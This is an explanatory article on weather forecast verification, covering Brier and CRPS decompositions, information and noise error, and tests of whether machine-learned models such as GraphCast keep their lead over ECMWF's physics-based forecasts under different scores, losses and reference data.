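In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the average Brier score into parts with separate meanings. Suppose a forecaster uses only a few distinct probabilities. Let P be one of these, w the share of occasions on which the forecaster states it, and f the frequency of the event on those occasions. Let b be the base rate, the frequency of the event over all occasions. Then

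Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ w (f − P)²

resolution = Σ w (f − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

where the sums run over the distinct probabilities. The reliability term is an error, so 0 means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how far apart the forecasts sort the occasions on which the event is likely from those on which it isn't, so more is better. Uncertainty depends only on the event.

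Suppose a forecaster predicts an event with a base rate of 0.5. Half the time the forecaster says 0.9, and the event happens in 70% of those cases. The other half of the time the forecaster says 0.1, and the event happens in 30% of those cases. Both groups give the same values, so reliability is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04 and resolution is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
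|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recalibrated: 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 score no better than a constant forecast of 0.5, because overconfidence cancels the value of the information in them. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3 lowers the Brier score to 0.21 but leaves resolution at 0.04, because the forecaster still sorts the occasions into the same two groups. If better observations let the forecaster identify occasions on which the event happens 80% or 20% of the time, and the stated probabilities match, resolution rises to 0.09 and the score falls to 0.16. A training log that recorded only the Brier score would show both changes as progress, although only the second adds information.

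Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a simpler way to compute the same parts. The analyst scores the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts, and a simple reference such as the base rate. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, and resolution is the reference score minus the recalibrated score. Here, both are 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. This method works for any score, provided the analyst can justify how they recalibrated the forecasts and which reference they chose.

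#### Why post-processing cannot add resolution

Zhu and Ebert give the practical rule that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Bröcker proved more generally, for strictly proper scores, that a forecast computed only from an older forecast has at most the older one's resolution.

Merging forecast categories can lower resolution. Suppose a reliable forecaster says 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 equally often, for an event with a base rate of 0.5. Resolution is the average of 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which is 0.05. If an editor merges the top two categories into 0.7 and the bottom two into 0.3, resolution falls to 0.04. Nobody can recover the lost 0.01 from the merged forecasts, because they no longer distinguish 0.8 from 0.6 or 0.4 from 0.2. Relabelling the four categories keeps resolution at 0.05 as long as they stay distinct, even if the new numbers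 are badly distorted.

The rule applies only to processing that uses the forecast alone. A correction that also uses the height of a weather station or a second model's forecast adds new information and can raise resolution.

Recalibration can also overfit. In the example above, suppose the forecaster said 0.9 on only 10 occasions and 0.1 on another 10. An analyst who recalibrates to the observed frequencies and scores the result on the same 20 occasions should expect a Brier score of about 0.189, which is better than the true potential of 0.21. On new occasions, the same recalibrated forecasts would average about 0.231, because frequencies from 10 occasions are imprecise. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the usual calculation is too optimistic for this reason. If every stated probability occurs only once, recalibration replaces each one with 0 or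 1 to match the outcome, so even random forecasts get a perfect score on that record.

### Splitting squared error into information and noise

Murphy's decomposition applies to probabilities, but many weather models produce a single map for each time. *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2025) splits the error of such a forecast into two parts, building on measures that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024. Bonavita and Geer, who work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), wanted to detect forecasts that have lower error because they are too smooth.

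The method treats a map as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each location. Subtracting climatology gives a forecast anomaly and a true anomaly. Let F be the root-mean-square size of the forecast anomaly, which meteorologists call its activity or amplitude, and T the size of the true anomaly. Let ρ be the anomaly correlation, which is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. By the cosine rule for triangles,

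RMSE² = F² + T² − 2FTρ

Now split the forecast anomaly into a part that lies along the true anomaly and a part at right angles to it. The part along the truth has length Fρ, which Bonavita and Geer call information. The part at right angles has length F√(1 − ρ²) and has no overall relation to what happened. This gives two errors:

information error = |T − Fρ|

noise error = F√(1 − ρ²)

The two errors are at right angles, so their squares add up to RMSE². In routine use, Bonavita and Geer also subtract the average anomaly over the region, weight each location by its area, and then average the scores over many forecasts. After these steps, the squares add up to RMSE² only approximately.

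Suppose the true anomaly has size 1 and the correlation is 0.6. A forecast with a realistic amplitude of 1 has an information error of 0.4, a noise error of 0.8 and an RMSE of √0.8, or 0.894. Multiplying the forecast anomaly by 0.6 lowers the noise error to 0.48 and the RMSE to 0.8, but raises the information error to 0.64. No other amplitude gives a lower RMSE at this correlation, because the minimum is always where the forecast amplitude equals the correlation times the true amplitude (F = ρT). Training on squared error therefore pushes a model to damp its forecasts as they become less certain.

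The incentive to damp a forecast is greatest at long range, where its correlation with the true anomaly approaches zero. There, an undamped forecast has an RMSE √2 times the size of the true anomaly, while a forecast of climatology has an RMSE equal to that size. In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) cite the same factor: a perfect single forecast has √2 times the RMSE of the mean of a perfect ensemble, a set of forecasts that samples the possible weather. They conclude that any model whose single forecasts have a lower error than a perfect single forecast at long range must have artificially reduced its variance, and will underestimate the chance of unlikely events.

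The split can also show that a change that raises RMSE loses little information. ECMWF researchers reduced the artificial mixing in stable air above the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Outside the tropics, the RMSE of wind forecasts rose near the top of the troposphere, but most of the deterioration disappeared when Bonavita and Geer looked at information error. The forecasts had become more variable, as the researchers intended, and the extra error was noise. A change to the model's time-stepping had the opposite result. It lowered both RMSE and amplitude in the stratosphere, but information error increased in parts of the southern hemisphere.

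Another experiment gave ECMWF's system additional satellite measurements of microwave radiation. RMSE and both error components fell, while the amplitude F stayed about the same. If F doesn't change, the information Fρ can increase only if the correlation ρ increases, so this is good evidence that the forecasts contained more information.

### Potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues took another approach. Instead of measuring how much a model has damped its forecasts, they give every model the same thorough recalibration and score what comes out. The score they use is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, and y is the outcome, then

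CRPS = ∫ ( F(x) − 1{y ≤ x} )² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS thus adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. An equivalent formula is easier to use by hand:

CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. For example, if a forecast gives 10 °C and 14 °C equal chances and the temperature turns out to be 13 °C, the average distance to the outcome is 2 and half the average distance between draws is 1, so the CRPS is 1. A forecast of a single value has no spread, and its CRPS is the absolute error.

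#### Converting single forecasts into probabilities

The recalibration method, isotonic distributional regression, assumes only that a higher forecast never implies a lower distribution of outcomes.

| Forecast (°C) | Outcome (°C) | Distribution after regression | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 for certain | 0 |
| 12 | 15 | 13 or 15, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 14 | 13 | 13 or 15, equally likely | 0.5 |
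| 16 | 17 | 17 for certain | 0 |

The calculation sorts the days by forecast, then marks each day 1 if the outcome was at or below a threshold, say 14 °C, and 0 otherwise. This gives 1, 0, 1, 0. These numbers should never rise as the forecast rises, but here they rise between the 12 °C and 14 °C forecasts. The method averages neighbouring values until the rise disappears, giving 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0. These are the probabilities of an outcome at or below 14 °C. Repeating the step for every threshold gives a full distribution for each day, and the potential CRPS is the average CRPS of these distributions, here 0.25 °C.

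The reference forecast gives the distribution of all four outcomes every day. Its CRPS is 1.25, so the potential skill score is (1.25 − 0.25) / 1.25, or 0.8. A model that always put the days in reverse order would get 1.25, the same as the reference. The method doesn't reward a reversed relationship, even though a user who noticed it could exploit it.

Only the order of the forecasts enters the calculation. Doubling all four would raise the mean absolute error from 1.5 to 12 but leave the potential CRPS at 0.25. Squaring them would also leave it unchanged, since any increasing transformation keeps the days in the same order. This is why the four series in the simulation all scored 3.52.

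*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) connects this method to Murphy's. It uses isotonic regression to split the average CRPS into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, which correspond to his reliability, resolution and uncertainty. In the four-day example, recalibration reduces the average CRPS from 1.5 to 0.25, so miscalibration is 1.25. The reference forecast scores 1.25, which is the uncertainty, and the recalibrated forecasts improve on it by 1.0, which is the discrimination. The original score is therefore 1.5 = 1.25 − 1.0 + 1.25. For the same outcomes and recalibration method, a lower potential CRPS means higher resolution.

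Siegert found that the amount of resolution also depends on the reference. Forecasts of average European summer temperature for 27 years had a resolution of 0.079 degrees against climatology, but only 0.043 against a forecast based on the previous summer, which picks up part of the warming trend. Recalibrating the forecasts with a different method changed their CRPS only from 0.138 to 0.136 degrees.

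#### How optimistic is it?

Potential CRPS uses the test outcomes to recalibrate the forecasts and then scores them on those same outcomes. In the four-day example, the method assigns certainty to 11 °C and 17 °C based on one day each. Nobody could have issued those distributions in advance. The potential skill score can't go below zero, so even a model producing random numbers would tend to show a little skill.

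The assumption about order prevents recalibration from assigning each distinct forecast its own outcome, which would give every model a perfect score. Gneiting and colleagues describe the measure, computed from about 730 forecasts at each location, as slightly optimistic compared with fitting the distributions to past data. They also expected an error in the other direction, because weather services build their probability forecasts from more than one model run.

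Comparing the potential CRPS of ECMWF's main physics-based model with the actual CRPS of its operational ensemble shows how the errors balance. The two agreed closely across locations, though potential CRPS was somewhat too optimistic one day ahead and too pessimistic at seven and ten days. The agreement supports using potential CRPS as a rough estimate of what a forecasting system could achieve. It isn't direct evidence about overfitting, because two opposite errors can cancel out. An analyst can remove the optimism by fitting the regression to one year and scoring it on another.

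#### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz and colleagues proposed an earlier way to evaluate single forecasts probabilistically. They combine a model's forecasts for the same moment, started at different times, into an ensemble. Their version uses nine forecasts started 12 hours apart. For a nominal lead time of five days, the members started between three and seven days before that moment. They weight all nine equally and compute the CRPS.

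The method needs only an archive of single forecasts and has few settings to tune. It also penalises a model that damps its forecasts, because the nine members then lie too close together and the ensemble is overconfident. Potential CRPS would not penalise damping of the forecasts that preserved their order.

Some members of the lagged ensemble start later than a real five-day forecast could, so they use information that forecast would not have. Brenowitz and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and found that the lagged ensemble scored better on average than ECMWF's operational ensemble. Gneiting and colleagues consider it a decidedly optimistic estimate of operational performance. The bias matters less when comparing models, because every model benefits from the later starts, though not necessarily by the same amount.

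### Does information error measure resolution?

Bonavita and Geer propose information error as a measure of statistical resolution, and they agree with Zhu and Ebert that post-processing cannot improve resolution. These claims conflict, because multiplying an anomaly by a constant is about the simplest form of post-processing, and it changes information error. The table below adds a third amplitude to the earlier example. Its last column assumes normally distributed anomalies and a large number of cases.

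| Forecast amplitude | RMSE | Information error | Noise error | Correlation | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

Multiplying or dividing converts any row into another, so by Bröcker's result all three forecasts have the same resolution. Correlation and potential CRPS are consistent with this. Information error ranges from 0 to 0.64 and is 0 for the forecast with the largest RMSE.

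A nearly useless forecast can also have no information error. If its correlation is 0.1 and its amplitude is 10, the part along the true anomaly has length 1, so its information error is 0 while its noise error is 9.95. A forecast with a correlation of 0.9 and a realistic amplitude has an information error of 0.1, so it would rank lower on this measure.

Bonavita and Geer thought forecasters were unlikely to game the information score by raising amplitude, because in practice it would be very hard to make a model's weather unrealistically active without destroying its skill. That is plausible for changes to a model's physics, but it doesn't apply to multiplying the finished forecast by a constant, which leaves the correlation unchanged. They also say that taking the absolute value in the formula removes the problem, but the formula then penalises inflation only once Fρ exceeds T and still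 rewards it up to that point.

The measure is more useful for detecting damping. If RMSE falls while information error rises, a developer should suspect that the forecasts have merely become smoother. Bonavita and Geer recommend monitoring amplitude as well, and an analyst can calculate the correlation from all three figures. The ratio of information to noise, ρ/√(1 − ρ²), doesn't depend on amplitude, so it would be a better candidate for a measure of resolution. It ranks forecasts in the same order as correlation.

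Fewer transformations leave correlation unchanged. Multiplying a series by a positive constant does not affect it, but a curved transformation such as squaring does. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the correlations of the four equally informative series ranged from 0.641 to 0.648, and this small difference came only from the shapes of the transformations.

Potential CRPS is guaranteed to stay the same only if the transformation depends on the forecast value alone. Suppose the normal temperature is 0 °C in January and 10 °C in July, and a model forecasts 6 °C on a January day and 5 °C on a July day. Halving the anomalies (the differences from normal) changes the forecasts to 3 °C and 7.5 °C, so the July forecast is now the warmer one. If the analyst pools the whole year, the potential CRPS can change because the new values depend on the date as well as the original forecast.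 Computing the score within each season, or on anomalies, avoids this.

### The ensemble mean at day 10

The disagreement matters in practice for the mean of an ensemble. ECMWF runs an unperturbed "control" forecast and 50 others with slightly altered starting conditions and physics. Averaging the ensemble gives a smooth map. Bonavita and Geer compared the mean with the control over the northern hemisphere from 1 October 2023 to 20 January 2024, using the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard summary of large-scale weather.

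Ten days ahead, the ensemble mean had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the truth, compared with about 0.6 for the control. But the ensemble mean had less information, at 549 m²/s² compared with 626 m²/s² for the control. Bonavita and Geer conclude that the control had significantly higher resolution, and that the ensemble mean looked better only because it had less noise and a smaller amplitude.

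Rescaling the ensemble mean can test this conclusion. Multiplying every anomaly by 1.14 raises the mean's information to 626, the same as the control's, and raises its noise by 14%. With correlations of 0.7 for the mean and 0.6 for the control, the mean's noise rises from about 560 to 640, while the control's is about 835. The rescaled mean would match the control on information with roughly a quarter less noise and a smaller amplitude. These figures are approximate because the published ones are averages over many forecasts, but a correlation above 0.7 would favour the mean further.

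So the ensemble mean's lower information comes from its scale and doesn't show that it is worse at distinguishing weather patterns. If these correlations also held over time at each location, and anomalies were normally distributed, the ensemble mean's potential CRPS would be about 11% lower than the control's.

Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, add that the ensemble mean has the same information error as any single perturbed member. They say this is expected because post-processing cannot increase resolution. But the mean of a 50-member ensemble uses all 50 forecasts, so by Bröcker's result it can't have more resolution than the whole ensemble, though it can have more than any one member.

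The information score of an average of several maps is exactly the average of their scores, because projecting onto the true anomaly is a linear operation. Suppose two ensemble members each consist of 0.6 times the true anomaly plus independent noise of size 0.8. Their average still contains 0.6 times the true anomaly, but the noise shrinks to 0.8/√2, or 0.57, and the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.73. Averaging makes it easier to tell what the weather will be but leaves the information score unchanged. Real members share some of their errors, so averaging more of them helps less than this example suggests.

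The ensemble mean is still not a realistic weather map, because it smooths out storms whose position is uncertain. Someone who needs a physically possible sequence of weather should use an individual member. Information error and amplitude can reveal the smoothing, but potential CRPS can't, because it measures what forecasts could achieve after recalibration. Users of the raw output still need to know its actual errors. Gneiting and colleagues themselves think it is better in principle to agree on a loss function in advance when all competitors can target it.

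### What these methods cannot detect

All of these methods use only forecasts and outcomes, with no record of how the model produced its forecasts. Suppose a model had memorised the test year's weather during training and returned it as its forecasts. Its correlation would be 1, its information error and potential CRPS would be 0, and Murphy's decomposition would show the greatest possible resolution, because resolution measures how closely forecasts are associated with outcomes. If only some of the test data had leaked into training, the result would look like a real but smaller improvement.

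These methods also don't protect against choosing among versions of a model by their test results. Recalibration removes the advantage of training for the mean rather than the median, but it doesn't remove the luck that helps one version beat the others on the test year.

The outcomes used to check a forecast may be wrong. Weather centres often check forecasts against an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a recent model forecast. If the model has a bias where observations are sparse, the analysis may have the same bias. Bonavita and Geer checked their forecasts against analyses, and they say independent observations would be better when an experiment changes the observing system, because the analysis then changes along with the forecast.

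Potential CRPS also evaluates each location and variable separately. A model could forecast pressure and wind well individually but combine them in a physically impossible way, and its score would be no worse. Gneiting and colleagues recommend other checks for such relationships.

The division between what recalibration can and can't fix holds only while the statistics stay the same. In the Brier example, correcting 0.9 to 0.7 works as long as the event happens on 70% of those occasions. If the climate or the observing network changes and the frequency drops to 50%, the corrected forecasts become unreliable again, and the group's frequency no longer differs from the base rate of 0.5.

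## Did machine-learned weather models keep their lead on scores they were not trained on?

By 2023, machine-learned models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather matched or beat ECMWF's leading physics-based model on root-mean-square error up to ten days ahead. Most of these models are trained to reduce squared error or something close to it, so the comparison could not show how much of the lead came from forecasting skill. Researchers have since changed the score, the training loss, the data used as ground truth, and the kind of weather being forecast, and the models kept their lead under some of these changes but not all.

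### Why squared error blurs the weather

GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments and predicts the state six hours later. The quarter-degree version with 13 vertical levels outputs about 86 million numbers per step. For longer forecasts, it uses its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast needs 40 steps. Training compares the predictions with ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that reconstructs past weather from observations and a physics-based model. The loss is the squared error, weighted by variable and height. Developers train the model first on single steps and then on longer runs, up to 12 steps or three days.

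Squared error has a weakness that meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized once for missing the real storm and again for predicting one where there was none. Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of four towns, each equally likely, and raise the wind there by 10 m/s.

| Forecast | Expected squared error, summed over the towns |
|---|---|
| The full storm at one town | 150 |
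| No storm anywhere | 100 |
| A wind increase of 2.5 m/s at every town | 75 |

The only forecast that looks like real weather gets the worst score. The best score goes to a faint smear that will never occur.

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on squared error smooths some spatial scales more than others. It treats a weather map as a sum of waves of different lengths. The worse a model predicts waves of a given length, the more it must damp them to minimize squared error. Short waves are harder to predict, so they lose the most amplitude. The team followed waves about 400 km long as a coarser version of GraphCast trained. The model learned to damp these waves faster than it learned to predict them, and their amplitude then recovered only as far as the correlation between forecast and actual weather improved.

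### Changing the score

Gneiting and colleagues first applied potential CRPS, which recalibrates every model before scoring it, to an early generation of learned models. On three-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up, for 2017 and 2018, the physics-based models clearly won. On forecasts for 2020, the learned model GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model on surface pressure, temperature and wind speed at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat ECMWF's model on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature.

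All three models in that comparison started from ECMWF's operational analysis. If the GraphCast forecasts came from the operational version, whose training data run to 2021, 2020 was not a held-out year for it.

Bonavita and Geer avoided this problem by testing GraphCast on March 2024 to February 2025 using information error, which rises when a model damps its forecasts. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, roughly 5.5 km up, GraphCast kept a lead of about 12 hours, meaning its forecasts were about as good as ECMWF forecasts issued half a day later for the same time. ECMWF's forecasts were as good or better for surface wind, surface pressure and temperature two metres above the ground. Bonavita and Geer conclude that much of GraphCast's apparent lead in these variables came from its weaker anomalies.

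The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about surface weather. The periods and model versions differ, but the measures alone could explain the difference, because potential CRPS is unaffected by damping that keeps the forecasts in the same order. GraphCast's raw surface forecasts could therefore be too damped and still contain more usable information than ECMWF's.

Potential CRPS can also favor a smooth model, though, because it recalibrates each location separately. Suppose broad patterns make up 75% of the variance at a location and fine detail the other 25%. A sharp model predicts the broad patterns perfectly and adds fine detail of realistic size in random places. Its correlation with the truth is 0.75. Removing the fine detail from its forecast raises the correlation to 0.87 and, if the values are normally distributed, lowers potential CRPS by about 24%. Blurring the whole map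 could remove this detail, but recalibrating one location can't, because it uses only the total forecast value there and has no way to separate the fine detail from the broad patterns.

A fair comparison should therefore blur the physics-based model's forecasts too. GraphCast's developers included such a test, comparing the models after optimal blurring. According to Subich and colleagues, it showed that GraphCast's skill did not come only from smoothing. This supports the potential CRPS result, though it doesn't make the raw surface fields any more realistic.

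### Changing the loss

If the loss causes the smoothing, a different loss should remove it. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff ran an early test of how changing the loss affects forecasts in *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* (2022). They trained 336 neural networks, each with a different loss, to predict thunderstorms around Taiwan one hour ahead from satellite images. Some losses compared forecasts and radar pixel by pixel. Others compared neighbourhoods of pixels, or only storms within a certain range of sizes, so that small errors in position would be penalised less.

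Many of these losses produced unusable forecasts. Networks trained on the Dice coefficient, which gave as much credit for correctly predicting no storm as for predicting one, typically gave probabilities below 5%. Networks trained on the critical success index, which gives no credit for correct "no storm" forecasts, gave probabilities above 95% over large areas. With neighbourhoods of 25 by 25 pixels, some networks produced checkerboard patterns, because the loss was calculated only from a summary of each neighbourhood and almost any small-scale pattern inside it went unpenalised.

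Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff dropped 216 of the networks after inspecting their maps and scored the remaining 120 on all 336 measures. Networks trained on ordinary pixel-by-pixel losses did surprisingly well across the measures, but those trained on storms filtered by size gave much better-calibrated probabilities. Losses that focused on small scales worked best for users with a low risk threshold, while large-scale losses worked best for those with a high one. The ranking used the 2017 validation data and left the 2018 test data for case studies, so it is better evidence of how losses affect forecasts than of the winners' exact skill.

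#### Retraining GraphCast to keep fine detail

Subich and colleagues applied the same idea to a global model, with a smaller change to the loss. At a single scale, let F be the amplitude of the forecast, T the amplitude of the truth, and ρ the correlation between them. The squared error is then

(F − T)² + 2FT(1 − ρ)

A model can shrink the second term by shrinking F. The adjusted loss replaces FT with the larger of F² and T²:

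(F − T)² + 2 max(F², T²)(1 − ρ)

Making F smaller than T now brings no benefit. With T = 1 and ρ = 0.6, reducing the forecast amplitude F from 1 to 0.6 lowers the squared error from 0.80 to 0.64 but raises the adjusted loss from 0.80 to 0.96.

They continued training the public GraphCast model with this loss on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested it on 2022. The extra training took about 26 days on one graphics processor, whereas training a comparable model from scratch takes about a year. They report that the model's effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which its weather looks realistic, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

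These two figures measure different things. The original model's limit is where its five-day forecasts had 25% less energy than the real atmosphere. The retrained model never lost energy in that way, so Subich and colleagues set its limit where its long forecasts began to have too much. The retrained model's fine detail is about the right strength, but much of it may still be in the wrong place.

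They therefore also used CRPS to score lagged ensembles, which combine forecasts started at different times. They compared training on the new loss with an equal amount of extra training on squared error and on absolute error. The table gives the CRPS at 7.5 days; lower is better.

| Version of GraphCast | 500 hPa geopotential (m²/s²) | 850 hPa temperature (K) | 700 hPa humidity (g/kg) | 850 hPa west–east wind (m/s) |
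|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 162.5 | 1.003 | 0.652 | 1.904 |
| Extra training, squared error | 155.7 | 0.949 | 0.652 | 1.886 |
| Extra training, absolute error | 155.4 | 0.947 | 0.624 | 1.859 |
| Extra training, adjusted loss | 153.3 | 0.935 | 0.634 | 1.882 |

Extra training with the old loss accounts for about three quarters of the gain in geopotential and temperature at this lead time. Without the extra comparisons, the new loss would have received credit for all of it. Across all four variables and three lead times, the model trained on absolute error had the best CRPS in 8 of 12 cases, and the model trained on the adjusted loss had the best in the other 4. Absolute error may have an advantage here because CRPS is built from absolute differences. But training on absolute error still blurred fine scales, which only the adjusted loss preserved.

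The error of the ensemble mean hardly changed, so sharpening the forecasts did not make them less accurate on large-scale weather. Rain was an exception, with worse CRPS at short lead times. A version trained with the adjusted loss on single six-hour steps produced even sharper forecasts, with more fine-scale energy, but its CRPS was worse than the original model's at five and 7.5 days for all four variables.

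### Changing what counts as the truth

Most of these comparisons use an analysis or reanalysis as the truth. A learned model may have trained on the same product and started its forecasts from it, so it can improve its score by reproducing that product's biases as well as by predicting the weather.

Gneiting and colleagues tested how much the choice of truth matters by scoring the same 2020 forecasts against two versions of it. They compared ECMWF's model, which starts from the operational analysis, with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ERA5. For pressure and wind speed, GraphCast generally came first, Pangu-Weather second and ECMWF's model third, whichever truth they used. For two-metre temperature, the order depended on the choice, and at very many locations the differences in score from ECMWF's model were not statistically significant.

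Learned models that start from ERA5 also have a small advantage that a real forecast would not have, because ERA5 uses observations from several hours after the forecast's nominal starting time. GraphCast's next-day temperature forecasts scored noticeably better when they both started from ERA5 and were judged against it. Comparisons in which all models start from the operational analysis are fairer, and GraphCast led in those.

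Neither product is an independent observation, however. Subich and colleagues compared forecasts with weather stations in North America and with the official records of tropical cyclones. In winter, the 98th percentile of wind speed was about 11.5 m/s at the stations but only about 10 m/s in ECMWF's analysis. A model that reproduced the analysis perfectly would therefore underestimate strong winds by more than a tenth. The original GraphCast's five-day forecasts had weaker winds than the analysis at every percentile, while the retrained model matched the analysis. Both versions had realistic temperature extremes, probably because local temperature depends heavily on elevation, which the models receive as a fixed input.

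Cyclone forecasts followed the same pattern. For forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, the original and retrained models placed storms equally well, but the original predicted storms that were too weak, increasingly so as lead time grew. For Hurricane Ian, the strongest Atlantic storm of that season, both models were within about 125 km of the right position five days ahead, but the original predicted an unrealistically weak storm. A model that blurs its forecasts can still get a cyclone's track right because winds over thousands of kilometres steer the storm, but the storm's strength depends on small-scale detail, which training on squared error removes.

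These tests compare two versions of GraphCast with observations and with ECMWF's analysis. They show that the choice of reference data can hide a model's error. They don't include ECMWF's forecasts, so they can't show whether GraphCast or ECMWF's model matches station data better.

### Storms and records beyond the training data

A season's cyclones are new cases, but most resemble storms in the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of FourCastNet, another global weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and others were trained without category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from either the whole world or one ocean basin. They then tested every version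 on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast the category 5 storms accurately. A global average score didn't reveal this failure. Every version was trained with the same loss, so smoothing can't explain the difference. Versions whose training data lacked strong storms from only one basin still had some skill there, which suggests that they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

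Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. ECMWF's physics-based model had smaller errors on these events than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The learned models also predicted too few records.

Errors on record days alone are hard to interpret, because choosing days by their outcome favours forecasts that exaggerate. A forecaster who predicted a heat record every day would do very well on the days when one occurred. The shortage of predicted records is more informative, because false alarms would have raised that count. The shortage is probably due partly to smoothing and partly to a failure to extrapolate. Subich and colleagues note that they have not shown that their sharper model does any better on weather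 unlike its training data.

### Is a realistic forecast a better one?

*What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) separates three properties that people often combine under the word "realism". A forecast can be close to what happened on a given day. Its long-run statistics, such as average and variability, can match those of the weather. Or it can be physically possible, meaning consistent with what scientists know about the atmosphere.

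Ordinary scores measure how close a forecast is to what happened, and the energy at different scales is one test of whether its statistics are realistic. Other checks look for features that are physically impossible. For example, Bonavita (2024) examined the ageostrophic wind, the part of the wind that departs from a balance between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation. It helps drive rising air and the growth of storms. Bonavita and Geer cite this work as finding that early learned models produced overly smooth and unphysical forecasts, with too little energy at long lead times. Other researchers add a small disturbance to the starting state and check whether the model responds as the real atmosphere would.

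Storm Ciarán in 2023 shows why the three properties need separate checks. Ben-Bouallègue describes a case study in which learned models captured the storm's track well, so their forecasts would have scored highly on position. But the models generally underestimated the storm's strongest winds and sometimes misrepresented the physical processes as it intensified.

Improving one property of a forecast can make another worse. Restoring variability to a forecast that is too smooth can raise its squared error, for the reason the four-town example shows, whereas correcting one that is too cold on average lowers the error. A physically possible forecast can also be wrong, for example by putting a storm over the wrong town. Ben-Bouallègue adds that physical realism is sometimes more a desirable property than something users need, and that meteorologists still disagree about how to measure it, or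 whether they can.

Some users have good reason to choose the smooth forecast. Bonavita and Geer accept that low expected error will always be paramount to forecast users. An electricity company whose costs rise with the square of its temperature error should want the conditional mean, even if the map looks unrealistic. The lower error saves that company money, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned more about the weather. ECMWF could offer much of the same benefit by smoothing its own forecasts.

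The smooth map is a poor guide for storm warnings. It shows a wind increase of 2.5 m/s at each of the four towns, which is too small to trigger a warning at any of them. The sharp map would warn one town and be wrong three times out of four. A forecast that gave each town a 25% chance of the full storm would serve both users better.

### Do ensemble models solve the problem?

Newer learned models provide such probabilities by producing an ensemble of forecasts. Developers often train them on CRPS, which, unlike squared error, does not reward each member for being close to the mean. If Gneiting and colleagues are right about probability forecasts, the choice among proper scoring rules should also matter less for these models.

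Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, put this to the test with three versions of AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's learned ensemble model. They trained one on CRPS, which scores each location separately. They trained another on the energy score, which treats the whole map as one object:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the ensemble, y is the true map, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two maps. This is the CRPS formula with distances between maps in place of differences between numbers. The remaining version used the energy score on small neighbourhoods, plus a weak term for the whole map. All three were trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 and made eight-member forecasts for 2022.

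Lang and colleagues found no noticeable difference in skill between the versions outside the tropics. In the tropics, the version trained on the neighbourhood score did best, and the one trained on the whole-map score did somewhat worse than the others. The conclusions were the same whether they judged the forecasts by CRPS or by either energy score, so no version's result depended on being judged by the score it was trained on. This is encouraging, although the models had a coarse grid of about one degree, and all the scores belong to the same mathematical family.

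Lang and colleagues then trained smaller models on 12 different losses and examined how the energy of the forecast changes was spread over spatial scales. Plain CRPS and the whole-map energy score both controlled small-scale variability poorly. CRPS can miss this because it scores each location separately. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain. In one ensemble, the towns are always both wet or both dry, while in another, rain in one town is independent of rain in the other. Both ensembles get the same CRPS at each town, but the chance of rain in both towns is 50% in the first and 25% in the second, a difference that matters for managing the river between them.

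Losses that scored several spatial scales separately gave more realistic fields. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the exact form of the loss. Lang and colleagues chose only roughly appropriate weights, and they warn that larger models or longer training might reduce the differences. ECMWF's operational learned ensemble now uses this kind of multi-scale loss.

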